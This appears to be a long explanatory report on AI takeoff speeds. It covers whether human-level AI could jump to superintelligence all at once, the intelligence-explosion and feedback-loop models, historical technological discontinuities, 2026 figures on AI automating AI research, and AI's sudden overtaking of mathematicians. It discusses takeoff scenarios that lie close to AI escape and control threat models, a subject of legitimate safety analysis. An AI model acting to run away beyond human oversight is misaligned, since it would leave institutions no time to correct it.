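# Whether an all-at-once AI transition would leave no time to adjust, and what warning time is worth

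## What a "wall" of AI progress means

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are computer programs that do work for which people need intelligence, such as translating, diagnosing or proving theorems. Their abilities have grown for decades, mostly gradually. Some researchers expect these systems first to match people across most mental work (human-level AI, often called artificial general intelligence or AGI) and later to surpass them by a wide margin (superintelligence). People disagree sharply about how long it would take to get from one to the other. Schools, courts and governments could adapt along the way if it took a generation, but if it took an afternoon, they would have to rely on whatever they already had in place. Would such a sudden change really leave no time to adjust, and how much would advance notice help?

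A wall is a rise in AI capability so abrupt that society meets the whole change at once. From the same starting point, the same change could come overnight, evenly over two years, or evenly over twenty. The overnight path is a wall, and the other two are slopes, the two-year one very steep. After one year, people on the overnight path would face the entire change, people on the two-year path half of it, and people on the twenty-year path a twentieth. All three paths lead to the same world, but they differ in how much of the change people can see, try out and correct before the rest arrives.

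Assuming an even rise is a simplification that can hide how steeply the slopes end. If capability instead doubles ten times at regular intervals, about half of the total gain comes in the last doubling. That is the last two years of a twenty-year transition, or roughly the last ten weeks of a two-year one.

Whether a rise looks like a wall also depends on the timescale. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) plots world economic output over 10,000 years, and the line stays flat until it turns upward at what looks like a right angle. When he plots output from 1700 onwards, the line is a curve. Nobody who lived through industrialisation experienced it all at once. For AI, the relevant timescale is the time people would need to respond. A rise is a wall for them if it is over before they can finish even a first response. The same rise could therefore be a wall for a parliament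 but a slope for a software company that can respond faster.

### Stalls, horizons and explosions

In headlines, AI "hitting a wall" usually means the opposite, that progress stops. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus used the phrase that way in the title of a 2022 essay on deep learning, the method behind current systems. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, describes the views of people who expect such a plateau. They cite weak causal reasoning in current systems and a limited stock of good human-written text for training. A stall would give everyone more time to adjust.

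Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, described another wall in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He reported that writers of technically careful science fiction had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". They had once placed the unknowable millions of years ahead, but now their extrapolations reached it soon. This wall is a limit on prediction and is not necessarily connected with speed. A change can take a century and still lead to an outcome nobody can picture, and an overnight change can be predictable, as when a country switches currency on an announced date.

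The two ideas are easy to conflate because Vinge held both. He also expected the change to be extremely quick, "perhaps in the blink of an eye", and thought it might surprise even the researchers who set it off. Some later definitions combine the ideas. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* defines the event as a radical discontinuity in history, triggered by AI comprehensively more intelligent than humans, that is over within perhaps a decade and has outcomes that are practically impossible to foresee. Because that definition allows about a decade, a gradual change over ten years could meet it.

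Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), an early writer on the risks of superintelligence, complained about this kind of mixture on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog. He sorted talk of a "singularity" into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a strong one.

The Accelerating Change school, whose best-known advocate is Ray Kurzweil, is based on the observation that technology speeds up the development of more technology. Its strong claim is that progress follows smooth curves, usually exponential, so one can forecast AI's arrival fairly precisely. Someone who believes this should expect plenty of notice. The strong claim of Vinge's Event Horizon school implies nothing about the pace of progress. It holds that predicting what a superhuman mind would do requires being as intelligent as it is, just as predicting the next move of the chess computer Deep Blue requires playing at its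 level.

Only the Intelligence Explosion school, Yudkowsky's own, has something like a wall as its strong claim. In its account, AI systems improve AI research, which produces better AI systems, and the loop repeats. Yudkowsky compared this to nuclear fission, because the process runs away if each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If each sets off 0.9, a single initial improvement leads to a total of ten and the process dies out. If each sets off 1.1, the fiftieth round alone brings about 117. The speed of the process also depends on the generation time, which is the time for one turn of the loop. Fifty rounds take fifty years if the generation time is a year, but about seven weeks if it is a day. Yudkowsky's strong claim therefore also needs a short generation time, which he supplied by supposing that progress would move at the speed of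 transistors instead of neurons.

He observed that the three core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, extending today's curves to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, contradicts both the claim that the future becomes unpredictable after that point and the claim that progress surges.

### How fast is fast?

Writers on AI call the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability the takeoff. In Bostrom's chapter on its speed, takeoff starts when the most capable system matches a typical adult who has the information and tools available in a developed country, and it ends when a system vastly exceeds the combined intellect of humanity. When takeoff starts doesn't determine how long it lasts, so someone could believe that human-level AI is very distant and also that takeoff will last only a day. Bostrom distinguishes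 three takeoff speeds by what people would have time to do.

| Takeoff | Duration | What people would have time for, according to Bostrom |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Decades or centuries | Trying one approach after another, training new experts, negotiating treaties, building new infrastructure |
| Moderate | Months or years | Some response with systems that already exist; little analysis or testing, and no new political or security systems |
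| Fast | Minutes, hours or days | Hardly any deliberation; at most some simple actions, either elementary or planned in advance |

On this scale, the twenty-year path is slow, the two-year path is moderate and the overnight step is fast. Early preparation is more valuable when the takeoff is faster. Bostrom expects better solutions to make most earlier preparations obsolete in a slow takeoff, but in a fast one he thinks humanity's fate depends essentially on what people put in place beforehand.

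Authors use different terms for takeoff speeds, which makes their claims hard to compare. Sarma (2017), in *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, distinguishes only hard takeoff (minutes, hours or days) and soft takeoff (perhaps many months or years), so a two-year rise that Bostrom would call "moderate" is "soft" in Sarma's terms.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a different yardstick in 2018. He called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Even a slow takeoff in this sense would be fast by recent standards. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 per cent a year, whereas the growth rates Bostrom cites for the recent past double output in a little under twenty years. If growth started at 3 per cent and the rate doubled each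 year, it would pass through 6, 12, 24 and 48 per cent and reach 96 per cent. Output would double over the four years from 6 to 48 per cent, so this would count as a slow takeoff, although the economy would go from ordinary growth to nearly doubling every year within five years.

A takeoff faster than Christiano's "slow" one would still be very unusual. *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling*, by AI Impacts, a group that studies the prospects of AI, applies the same rule to periods of any length and finds two apparent exceptions in history. World output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, but had never before doubled in four thousand years or less. Something similar probably happened between 10,000 and 4000 BC, about when farming began. Estimates for those millennia are sparse, so both cases are weak evidence. The more useful finding is that the Industrial Revolution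 was not an exception. Bostrom cites estimates by the economist Robin Hanson that output doubled every 909 years in farming societies and doubles every 6.3 years in fully industrial ones, yet the world passed through the rates in between.

Both yardsticks measure duration, whereas a discontinuity is a jump well above the previous trend. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts measures its size as the number of years of earlier progress that would have produced the same gain. If a rating has risen by 50 points a year and a new program adds 250 at once, the discontinuity is five years. AI Impacts found a slightly larger one in computer chess in 2007, and regards jumps of over ten years as rare. It excludes cases where a quantity rises from zero for the first time. The first scooter of a new brand, for example, represents infinitely many years of progress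 in the number of such scooters, but nobody needs to prepare for it.

The measure takes judgement because it depends on an estimate of how the old trend would have continued. It is also relative to how fast the field usually moves, so a discontinuity can be nowhere near a wall, as with the 2007 jump in chess. Ten years' worth of progress may be trivial in a field that barely moves, while one year's worth may upset a profession in a field that moves very quickly.

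A wall does not require a discontinuity either. AI Impacts grants that a feedback loop in which each step is only a little quicker than the last would not strictly be a discontinuity, but says it could look much the same to people living through it. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) explicitly states that a takeoff can be fast and still continue previous trends, with no developer far ahead of the others and no AI-driven feedback loop.

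A growth curve can have a literal wall. Suppose each doubling of capability takes half as long as the one before, so the first takes twelve months, the second six and the third three. Infinitely many doublings then fit into twenty-four months, and the curve rises towards a vertical line at that date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, published by the research organisation Forethought, shows that such growth is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest, because the generation time, which is the time each turn of the loop takes, has to fall rapidly towards zero. If a turn can never take less than a month, for example, growth may still outpace any exponential, but there is no vertical line. The difference might not matter in practice to a legislature that sits a few times a year.

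### Walls in the laboratory and walls in daily life

So far "the change" has meant both what AI systems can do and what happens to people as a result. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues split it into stages. First a capability exists, probably inside the company that developed it. Companies then build it into widely used products and workflows, and finally it has measurable effects on productivity, jobs or national security. The gaps between these stages vary enormously. Electricity took two to four decades after factories first adopted it to raise productivity across American manufacturing, while ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its release. The RAND review cautions against assuming that the old gaps will hold for AI, partly because sufficiently capable systems might help deploy themselves.

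A wall at one stage can thus be a slope at the next. If a company's systems improved dramatically in a week but it released them gradually over five years, the public would experience a slope. Sarma and colleagues note that some people find fast progress in laboratories with slow spread outside especially worrying because outsiders would see little of the progress until the developers decided what to deploy. Conversely, if a company improved a system steadily in private for two years and then released it to everyone in a single day, the public would experience something close to a wall.

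Even without secrecy, steady technical progress can look abrupt in economic statistics. The LessWrong post *a slow takeoff might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and a part driven by everything else. Suppose, for illustration, that the AI part begins at 0.02 per cent of output and grows tenfold every year, while the rest grows by 3 per cent. Total output grows by about 3 per cent in the first year, 5 in the second and 20 in the third, then more than doubles in the fourth. The AI part grows at the same rate throughout, but it is too small to notice until shortly before it makes up most of the economy. Output rises by only about a third in the four years before the doubling (the first three years above and an earlier one at 3 per cent). Christiano's four-year doubling therefore does not come before the one-year doubling, and the post argues that this may happen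 even if AI develops slowly.

The example is extreme, but it shows a weakness of purely economic measures, which mix the pace of the technology with the pace of its effects. A contributor to another LessWrong discussion, *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, would rather measure the time from AI that triples the research labour available to a developer to AI that makes the best human scientists obsolete. That is a better guide to what is happening in laboratories. But a measure of the time people have to adjust must also include the effects they feel, because nobody adjusts to a capability they have never encountered.

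### Three claims about a wall

The case for treating a wall as a special problem, and not just as a very steep slope, rests on three claims.

- A sudden transition is hard to absorb whether the change is good or bad on balance for those it reaches.
- It leaves no adjustment period, that is, no time in which people and institutions live with part of the change before the rest arrives.
- It comes without warning, meaning evidence that reaches those who could act on it before the change does.

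*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, makes claims close to the last two. According to the essay, "there won't be much warning" in a fast takeoff, and researchers would have to finish the theory of AI safety beforehand, with no chance for trial and error. At least one writer, Sarma, directly disputes the claim about good and bad change, arguing that a hard takeoff would be less disruptive than a soft one if the first systems are well designed.

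Some of these claims can be true while others are false. A wall in felt effects leaves no adjustment period almost by definition, but a wall that exists only inside a laboratory may still leave one. A wall can also come with warning, as the announced change of currency shows. And a slope may share some of a wall's properties. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers a century of technological progress packed into a few years, which is a slope rather than a wall, and still concludes that by default there would be no time for extended deliberation or slow trial and error.

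## Whether AI capability could jump all at once

The usual argument that AI capability could jump all at once starts from a passage the British mathematician I. J. Good published in 1965. Good imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one than people can. The better machine could do the same, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion".

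Good's logic holds for a single step. If such a machine exists, and if greater intelligence produces better designs, it can produce at least one better machine. An intelligence explosion also requires later rounds to keep producing large enough improvements, and an all-at-once jump requires each round to be short as well. Good's passage contains no argument for these further premises, and most of the dispute since then has been about them.

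### Replies to the feedback loop

Paul Christiano disagrees with how this story begins, because he expects people to build an AI that is "mediocre at self-improvement" before anyone builds one that is great at it (quoted in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*). The self-improvement loop would then start weakly, and Good's machine would arrive after earlier AIs had already sped up progress. Christiano accepts that growth may run away, but he expects a visible period of fast progress before the very fast one. He still gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

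Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky on the subject in 2008, expected a gradual transition like the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Many people improved many technologies over decades, building on each other's work, and industrialisation didn't happen at a single moment. According to the same essay, this view is less relevant now because Hanson expected the first human-like AIs to be uploaded human brains, and machine learning has advanced much faster than uploading. That is a fair criticism of his forecast, but the case for a gradual transition doesn't depend on uploads. AI Impacts argues that positive feedback loops are common, but very few move fast enough and far enough to dominate everything else.

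The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) doubts that the gains would keep coming. He argues that the idea of an explosion rests on unsupported growth assumptions, and one of his reasons is that good ideas get harder to find. Chip-making is the standard example. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), cites an estimate that keeping chips on their old exponential trend takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. The report also explains how AI might avoid this problem. Training human researchers takes years, but a company with capable AI researchers could run about 20 times as many copies within hours by taking computing power from other work, or within weeks by installing more.

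Yudkowsky answers arguments from past trends by saying that those trends reflect the speed of human thought. Transistor density doubled every year and a half while human engineers did the work. A mind running a million times faster would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds, so if thinking were the only input, the next doubling would take about 47 seconds. But fast thinkers would still have to wait for factories and experiments, so the size of the speed-up would depend on how long they had to wait.

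### Humans, chimpanzees and thresholds

Yudkowsky also argues that AI capability could jump without a feedback loop. Human and chimpanzee brains have the same main parts, and the most obvious difference is that the human brain is three or four times larger. Humans have no special engineering module, yet only humans have been to the moon. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, takes this as evidence that our ancestors crossed a threshold. Their brains grew slightly at each step, and at some point a little more growth had enormous consequences.

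According to the essay, chimpanzees have roughly four times as many neurons as rhesus monkeys, and humans have roughly four times as many as chimpanzees, but only the second increase transformed the world. AI developers also enlarge their systems by large factors every few years, and Yudkowsky worries that one of these increases will have a similar effect, though most will be routine.

Christiano replies that evolution selected chimpanzees for surviving and reproducing as chimpanzees, so simple changes that would have made them far better at technology could go unused for millions of years. The essay compares this to a company that makes excellent products but forgot to set up a sales department. Once it does, sales go from nearly nothing to millions overnight. AI companies, however, are already looking for ways to make their products more useful. If a simple change would make a product ten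 times better, someone will probably find it early, when the product is still weak and the change matters less.

Yudkowsky grants that deliberately searching for general ability should change the capability curve, but he doesn't accept that the curve must then be smooth. Natural selection shaped human brains for chipping flint and outwitting rivals, and those same brains turned out to be good enough for nuclear engineering. General ability of that kind may come as a package, in which case 95 per cent of the package might give far less than 95 per cent of the benefit.

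AI Impacts doubts that the comparison is about individual intelligence. Humans may owe much of their success to language, which lets a group accumulate what its members discover. AI systems have had human language and science to learn from since early in their development, so they may already have passed whatever threshold this was. *If Anyone Builds It* concedes this, but suggests that a different deficit, such as poor long-term memory or an inability to keep learning, could be holding current systems back. Fixing that deficit could then make them much more capable all at once.

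I find no way to settle that from the anatomy of apes, and a report on AI should not pretend otherwise.

Whether AI seems to arrive all at once depends in practice on whether partial systems are useful. An AI that had to match people at everything before it could replace them at anything would by then be far better than people at most things, so its arrival would look like a jump. If AI can work alongside people while its abilities are still uneven, its strengths will come into use one at a time. Current systems are clearly useful in this way, which favours Christiano's view, though a missing ability could still hold back much of their potential.

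### How often technologies have jumped

Both sides in this debate cite precedents. Yudkowsky points to nuclear weapons, and Christiano points to ships and computers. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) counted discontinuities instead of relying on favourite examples.

The researchers gathered candidates from their own knowledge, online searches and other people's suggestions. For each they chose a measure with historical data, such as the amount of cotton one person could gin in a day, and estimated how fast it had been improving. They worked out how many years ahead of the old trend each new data point was. They called a jump large if it equalled at least 100 years of progress, and robust if they judged the earlier trend clear enough for the new point to lie well outside it.

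One investigation covered 38 trends in 21 case studies. Twenty of the trends contained a jump equal to at least ten years of progress at the previous rate. These jumps came from 63 events, only ten of which produced jumps that were both large and robust.

| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
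| Steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
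| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy released per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 per cent, contained at least one large, robust jump. The share among technologies in general is almost certainly lower, because the researchers went looking for jumps and were unlikely to come across trends in which nothing striking had happened. They therefore treat their figures as a loose upper bound. Even in this sample, a trend had roughly a 1 per cent chance of such a jump per decade. The two AI cases they studied, chess ratings and the 2012 image-recognition system AlexNet, had no jump of more than ten years.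 However, they had data for only part of some trends' history and may have missed jumps. By the end of the project, AI Impacts thought large discontinuities were more common than it had first believed, but still not very common.

Many of the ten jumps mattered less than their size suggests. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was faster for messages over about 1,400 words, and the cable failed after about a month. The *Great Eastern* never filled its cargo holds. Nuclear weapons did change the world abruptly, and they are the best precedent for Yudkowsky's view. Conventional explosives had gone from about half as powerful as TNT to twice as powerful over a thousand years, and the first atomic bombs were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT.

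The transatlantic flight is a more useful example for AI because it shows how steady progress can produce a jump. In 1903 the Wright brothers' aeroplane flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the speed of a fast liner a few years later. Aeroplanes kept getting faster, but none could cross the ocean, so they did not affect the record for the fastest crossing. When their range reached the necessary 1,600 miles or so, sixteen years of gains in speed showed up in that record at once. An AI's performance at a task could jump in the same way when it gains the one necessary ability it lacked. But anyone watching aeroplanes, and not just the crossing record, would have seen steady improvement throughout.

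### What a vertical rise would require

Ship sizes offer another kind of precedent. The Royal Navy's largest ships had been growing along a curve that would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s. By that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years early. But by many measures, about forty years passed before anyone built a ship larger than the *Great Eastern*. Models of an intelligence explosion often use the same kind of curve. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, published in August 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord asks when such a curve could describe AI.

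Let *A* stand for an AI system's capability and *t* for time. The standard model is

dA/dt = kA^r

The left side is the rate at which capability rises, *k* sets the overall pace, and *r* determines how strongly capability feeds back into progress. If *r* is 0, there is no feedback and capability rises in a straight line. If *r* is 1, doubling capability doubles the rate of progress, so growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same amount of time. If *r* is above 1, doubling capability more than doubles the rate, so each doubling takes less time than the last, and infinitely many fit into a finite time.

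If *r* = 2, *k* = 1 and capability starts at 1, then capability after t years is A = 1/(1 − t). It reaches 2 after half a year, 10 after 0.9 years and 100 after 0.99 years. Going from 10 to 100 takes about 33 days, and going from 100 to 1,000 takes about three. Capability grows without limit as t approaches one year. With *r* = 1, it would reach only about 2.7 after one year.

In economists' models of research, extra researchers speed up progress, but less than proportionally, because they duplicate one another's work. Progress also makes the remaining ideas harder to find. If AI does the research, a more efficient system lets the same chips run more AI researchers. *r* exceeds 1 if the benefit of that extra labour outweighs the growing difficulty of the problems. Thorstad in effect doubts that it would do so for long.

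Ord's main criticism is that the equation lets every improvement feed back instantly. In reality, people or AIs have to design, train and test the next system before it can contribute, so progress comes in steps that each take one generation time.

Suppose each turn of the loop takes six months and adds the square of the current capability. Starting from 1, capability goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million after two and a half years. That is extraordinarily fast, but the curve is never vertical, and bigger gains per turn wouldn't make it so. Any given date allows only a finite number of turns, and each adds a finite amount.

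If the first turn takes six months and each later turn takes half as long as the one before, any number of turns fits within twelve months. Capability therefore passes every finite level within that year, even if each turn adds only the same fixed amount.

Ord proves that a vertical rise requires the lengths of all the turns to add up to a finite time and the gains from all the turns to add up to an infinite amount. Turns can keep getting shorter without meeting the first condition. If the *n*th turn takes 6/*n* months, the first five take 6, 3, 2, 1.5 and 1.2 months, and the time per turn approaches zero. But ten turns take about 18 months, a hundred take about 31 and a thousand take about 45, and the total grows without limit.

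Each round of AI self-improvement could be shorter than the last for a while. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff pointed out in 1985 that if the researchers were AIs running on the computers they were improving, each doubling of computer speed would halve the time they needed for the next. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that this time could keep shrinking all the way to zero. An AI can redesign the software around a fixed model in seconds, but the gains from that alone probably run out quickly. Better methods for the main training of a model take months to develop, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades.

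He therefore considers a different path plausible, in which growth accelerates as machines replace people in the loop, settles into a much faster exponential once each cycle can get no shorter, and levels off as the system approaches some limit. This would still be cause for concern, because even if AI only made research ten times faster, without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade of progress.

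Some graphs of progress also go vertical because of the measure chosen. Suppose a system makes a mistake in 4 per cent of its working hours, then 3, 2, 1 and 0 per cent. Its average time between mistakes goes from 25 hours to 33, 50, 100 and infinity, although its error rate fell by one percentage point at every step. Ord similarly warns that the length of task a system can complete, a popular measure of AI progress, could become infinite for one set of tasks while the system still lacked creativity or the ability to learn on the job.

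### How much AI research AI does now

The feedback loop already exists, though people still direct it. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. By mid-August 2026, its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of AI effort for every workday of human labour.

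According to OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report, from November, the AI agents in October completed 46 per cent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that the figure covers tasks that researchers chose to delegate, so it doesn't mean that AI does 46 per cent of the company's research. Performance was also very uneven. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports a 79 per cent success rate for monitoring training runs and a 75 per cent failure rate for complex code used in running models.

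That unevenness limits the overall speed-up. If AI made 90 per cent of research work instantaneous and the other 10 per cent took as long as before, research would go ten times faster. If it did so for half the work, research would only double in speed. OpenAI expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks.

The trend is also steep at Anthropic. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites company figures showing that the share of research and development work AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent between March and August 2026. The paper's 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. They judge that AI could automate most, and possibly all, AI research within a few years, but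 that the productivity gains have not yet reached the level needed to set off an intelligence explosion.

They also estimate how full automation would affect the pace of progress. Historical data from three areas of AI research suggest that the benefit of extra research labour outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas. The average estimate implies that each doubling of software quality would take about 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first took 4.5 months, nine doublings would take about 17 months, after which progress would be ten times as fast as today.

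The calculation assumes that nothing else slows progress. On the same figures, the tenth doubling would take about 12 days, and the curve would become vertical less than two months after the ninth. But a leading company's training run can now last three months or more. Developers could partly avoid this delay by improving a model repeatedly after its main training, but nobody knows how much that would help. Experiments may also need more computing power as models grow, and the evidence is mixed on whether this would stop an explosion.

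The estimates are uncertain. For two of the three research areas, the range of plausible values includes cases in which progress would slow down after full automation. The data also come from years when computing power was growing rapidly, so some of the gains attributed to better software may have come from more chips. The estimates also leave out factors that could raise them, such as improvements made after a model's main training. They are therefore good evidence that a very fast rise is possible, but weak evidence about its date or speed.

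Genewein and colleagues doubt that the transition would be a single jump. In the first version of their report, which Google DeepMind released in June 2026, they suggested that society might face a series of transformative changes as AI brought breakthroughs in one area of science and technology after another. Some fields would have to wait for physical experiments, while others could advance as fast as computers allowed. They also say that AI progress might continue to accelerate, and they don't assume that a series of changes would mean slow progress.

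AI could therefore go from roughly human ability to far beyond it in hours or days only if one missing ability were holding back a great deal of hidden potential, or if the whole research loop, including training and experiments, shrank to a tiny fraction of its present length. Neither is impossible, but the first has few historical precedents and the second faces concrete obstacles. A rise over months or a few years would require much less extreme conditions. Research that ran ten times faster for two years would produce as much progress as twenty years at today's pace, and the evidence so far doesn't rule that out.

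## Whether sudden change is a problem even when it is good

Two years of research at ten times today's pace might bring treatments for dementia, new weapons, or both. According to the first of the three claims about a wall, people would struggle to absorb so much change so quickly, and they would struggle just as much whether it was good or bad.

"Independent of the sign" can also refer to the sign of the curve's acceleration, which is positive when progress is speeding up and negative when it is slowing down. On this reading, a wall could arrive in either case. Suppose scores on a test of AI ability rise by 4, 6, 8 and 10 points in successive years in one world, and by 10, 8, 6 and 4 points in another. Researchers in both worlds then add a missing ability, and the score jumps by 60 points. If such a jump is equally likely after either history, someone who watched only the scores could not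 have seen it coming. This reading is about warning and has no bearing on how hard the jump would be to live with.

It is also only partly true. A jump that depends on one missing ability, such as the range aeroplanes needed to cross the Atlantic, can follow any pattern of earlier progress. But a feedback loop that is about to run away should already be speeding progress up, so a slowdown would be some evidence against a jump of that kind.

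The claim about good and bad change is harder to settle, and most of the evidence from 2026 bears on it.

### Toffler's argument about speed

The American journalist Alvin Toffler made the best-known case that sudden change is a problem even when it is good. In *Future Shock* (1970), he argued that rapid change was making people in rich countries ill, and that its speed sometimes mattered more than its direction. His argument has four premises.

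1. The speed of a change has effects of its own, apart from where the change leads.
2. People can absorb only a limited amount of change in a given time.
3. Change is accelerating, in large part because technology helps to produce more technology.
4. When change outruns people's ability to respond, the gap causes stress, disorientation and poor decisions.

He concluded that society was heading for "a massive adaptational breakdown" unless people quickly learned to control the rate of change.

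Toffler supported the first premise by comparing future shock to culture shock. A Peace Corps volunteer in Borneo loses the familiar cues that make daily life easy, such as knowing whether "yes" means yes or whether a fixed price is really fixed. The volunteer chose to go and may come to love the place, but still has to relearn how to do ordinary things. Toffler described future shock as culture shock in one's own society, so people who experience it can't escape it by going home, as the volunteer can.

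The argument depends mostly on its second premise, and simple arithmetic shows how that premise could make it irrelevant whether a change is good or bad. Suppose a change forces a health ministry to make 120 decisions, and the ministry can make ten a month. If the change arrives evenly over two years, five decisions come up each month and the ministry keeps pace. If it arrives overnight, the ministry needs a year to clear the backlog, whether the change is a new plague or a cure for cancer. The difference is in what happens to patients during that year, since some would die of the plague while the ministry works out how to contain it, whereas a delayed cure would leave some to die of a cancer that doctors could already cure.

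The breakdown that Toffler predicted did not clearly occur. Hines (2014), in *Future Shock revisited*, thought people had proved more adaptable than Toffler forecast, because systems tend to return to equilibrium, though he conceded that it could be argued either way. People even came to like some of the changes that had worried Toffler, such as the "rental revolution" he described, in which people would own less and rent more. By 2014, Hines's colleagues in futures research were calling much the same thing "sharing" and saw good in it.

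This is a good objection to Toffler's forecast, but a weaker one to the idea that there is a limit to how fast people can adapt. People had more than forty years to get used to renting things, and someone who believes in a limit would expect them to manage a change that gradual. A more serious problem is that Toffler never established how much change is too much. Almost any outcome fits a theory with an unknown limit, and a government could not use it to tell whether a two-year transition would be too fast. Toffler complained that nobody had an adequate theory of adaptation, and he admitted to relying partly on anecdotes.

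He also mentioned an older idea that applies better to institutions, the sociologist William Ogburn's theory of cultural lag. In this theory, social stress comes from parts of society changing at different speeds. The theory doesn't depend on any claim about human psychology. For example, a court that receives cases faster than its judges can hear them will build up a backlog even if the judges stay calm.

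### The year AI overtook mathematicians

Mathematics in 2026 is the closest thing so far to a test of whether sudden change is a problem even when it is good. AI changed the field within months, and most of the change was good by the field's own aims, because mathematicians learned the answers to questions that had been open for decades or centuries.

One measure of the speed of AI progress is FrontierMath, a set of unpublished maths problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. Every model scored below 2 per cent at its launch in November 2024, according to Digital Applied (2026). Epoch later added a hardest level, Tier 4, with 50 problems that can take experts weeks. Wolf's *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (2025) gives the best Tier 4 score in July 2025 as 6.3 per cent, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* gives 13 per cent for GPT-5 Pro that autumn.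 Epoch had suggested that some of these problems might resist AI for decades, but in May 2026 the system described in *AI co-mathematician* (2026) solved 23 of the 48 that Epoch had kept private, or 48 per cent. Claude Fable 5 reached about 88 per cent in June, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98 per cent in September.

The rise between May and June looks steeper than it was because all scores went up when Epoch issued a corrected set of FrontierMath problems. It had found errors in 42 per cent of the originals. Even allowing for the correction, AI models went from solving almost none of the problems at the hardest level to solving almost all of them in fourteen months.

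At about the same time, AI began to settle open problems, which, unlike test problems, had no known answers. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points, as Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* recounts. In July, Claude Fable disproved the Jacobian conjecture with an equation short enough for a tweet. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The month AI conquered math* lists two more conjectures settled in the last nine days of that month, one of them 153 years old. On 1 August OpenAI published ten further results and put the computing cost of finding all ten solutions at roughly $2,000.

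A Millennium Prize problem, one of a handful that each carry a $1 million reward, was solved on 8 September. On 6 October OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems at once. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the papers fully solved 63 per cent of these problems and settled special cases of another 27 per cent. Ninety of the 372 were on a list of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics, which AI systems had helped to rank. The Riemann hypothesis was resolved on 20 November.

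As djbinder writes in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), AI alone, or people relying heavily on it, solved dozens of open problems within a few months, and nothing like this had happened before in science. The essay's closest comparison is to professional Go players after AlphaGo, a program that beat the best of them. Those players could keep competing with one another however strong the machines became, but mathematicians can't be the first to prove a theorem that AI has already proved.

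### How mathematicians took it

Terence Tao, perhaps the most famous living mathematician, told the field's main congress in July that AI had created "a crisis in our mathematical values and practices" (Howlett, *Mathematicians confront the AI apocalypse*, 2026). After that summer's events, the September result should not have come as a complete surprise, but to many it "felt sudden, almost violent", according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026). Two days later, the mathematician Ken Ono, who had left academia for an AI company, told about 150 people at Berkeley that they might be graduating into a profession that no longer existed. The angry audience interrupted every slide with questions.

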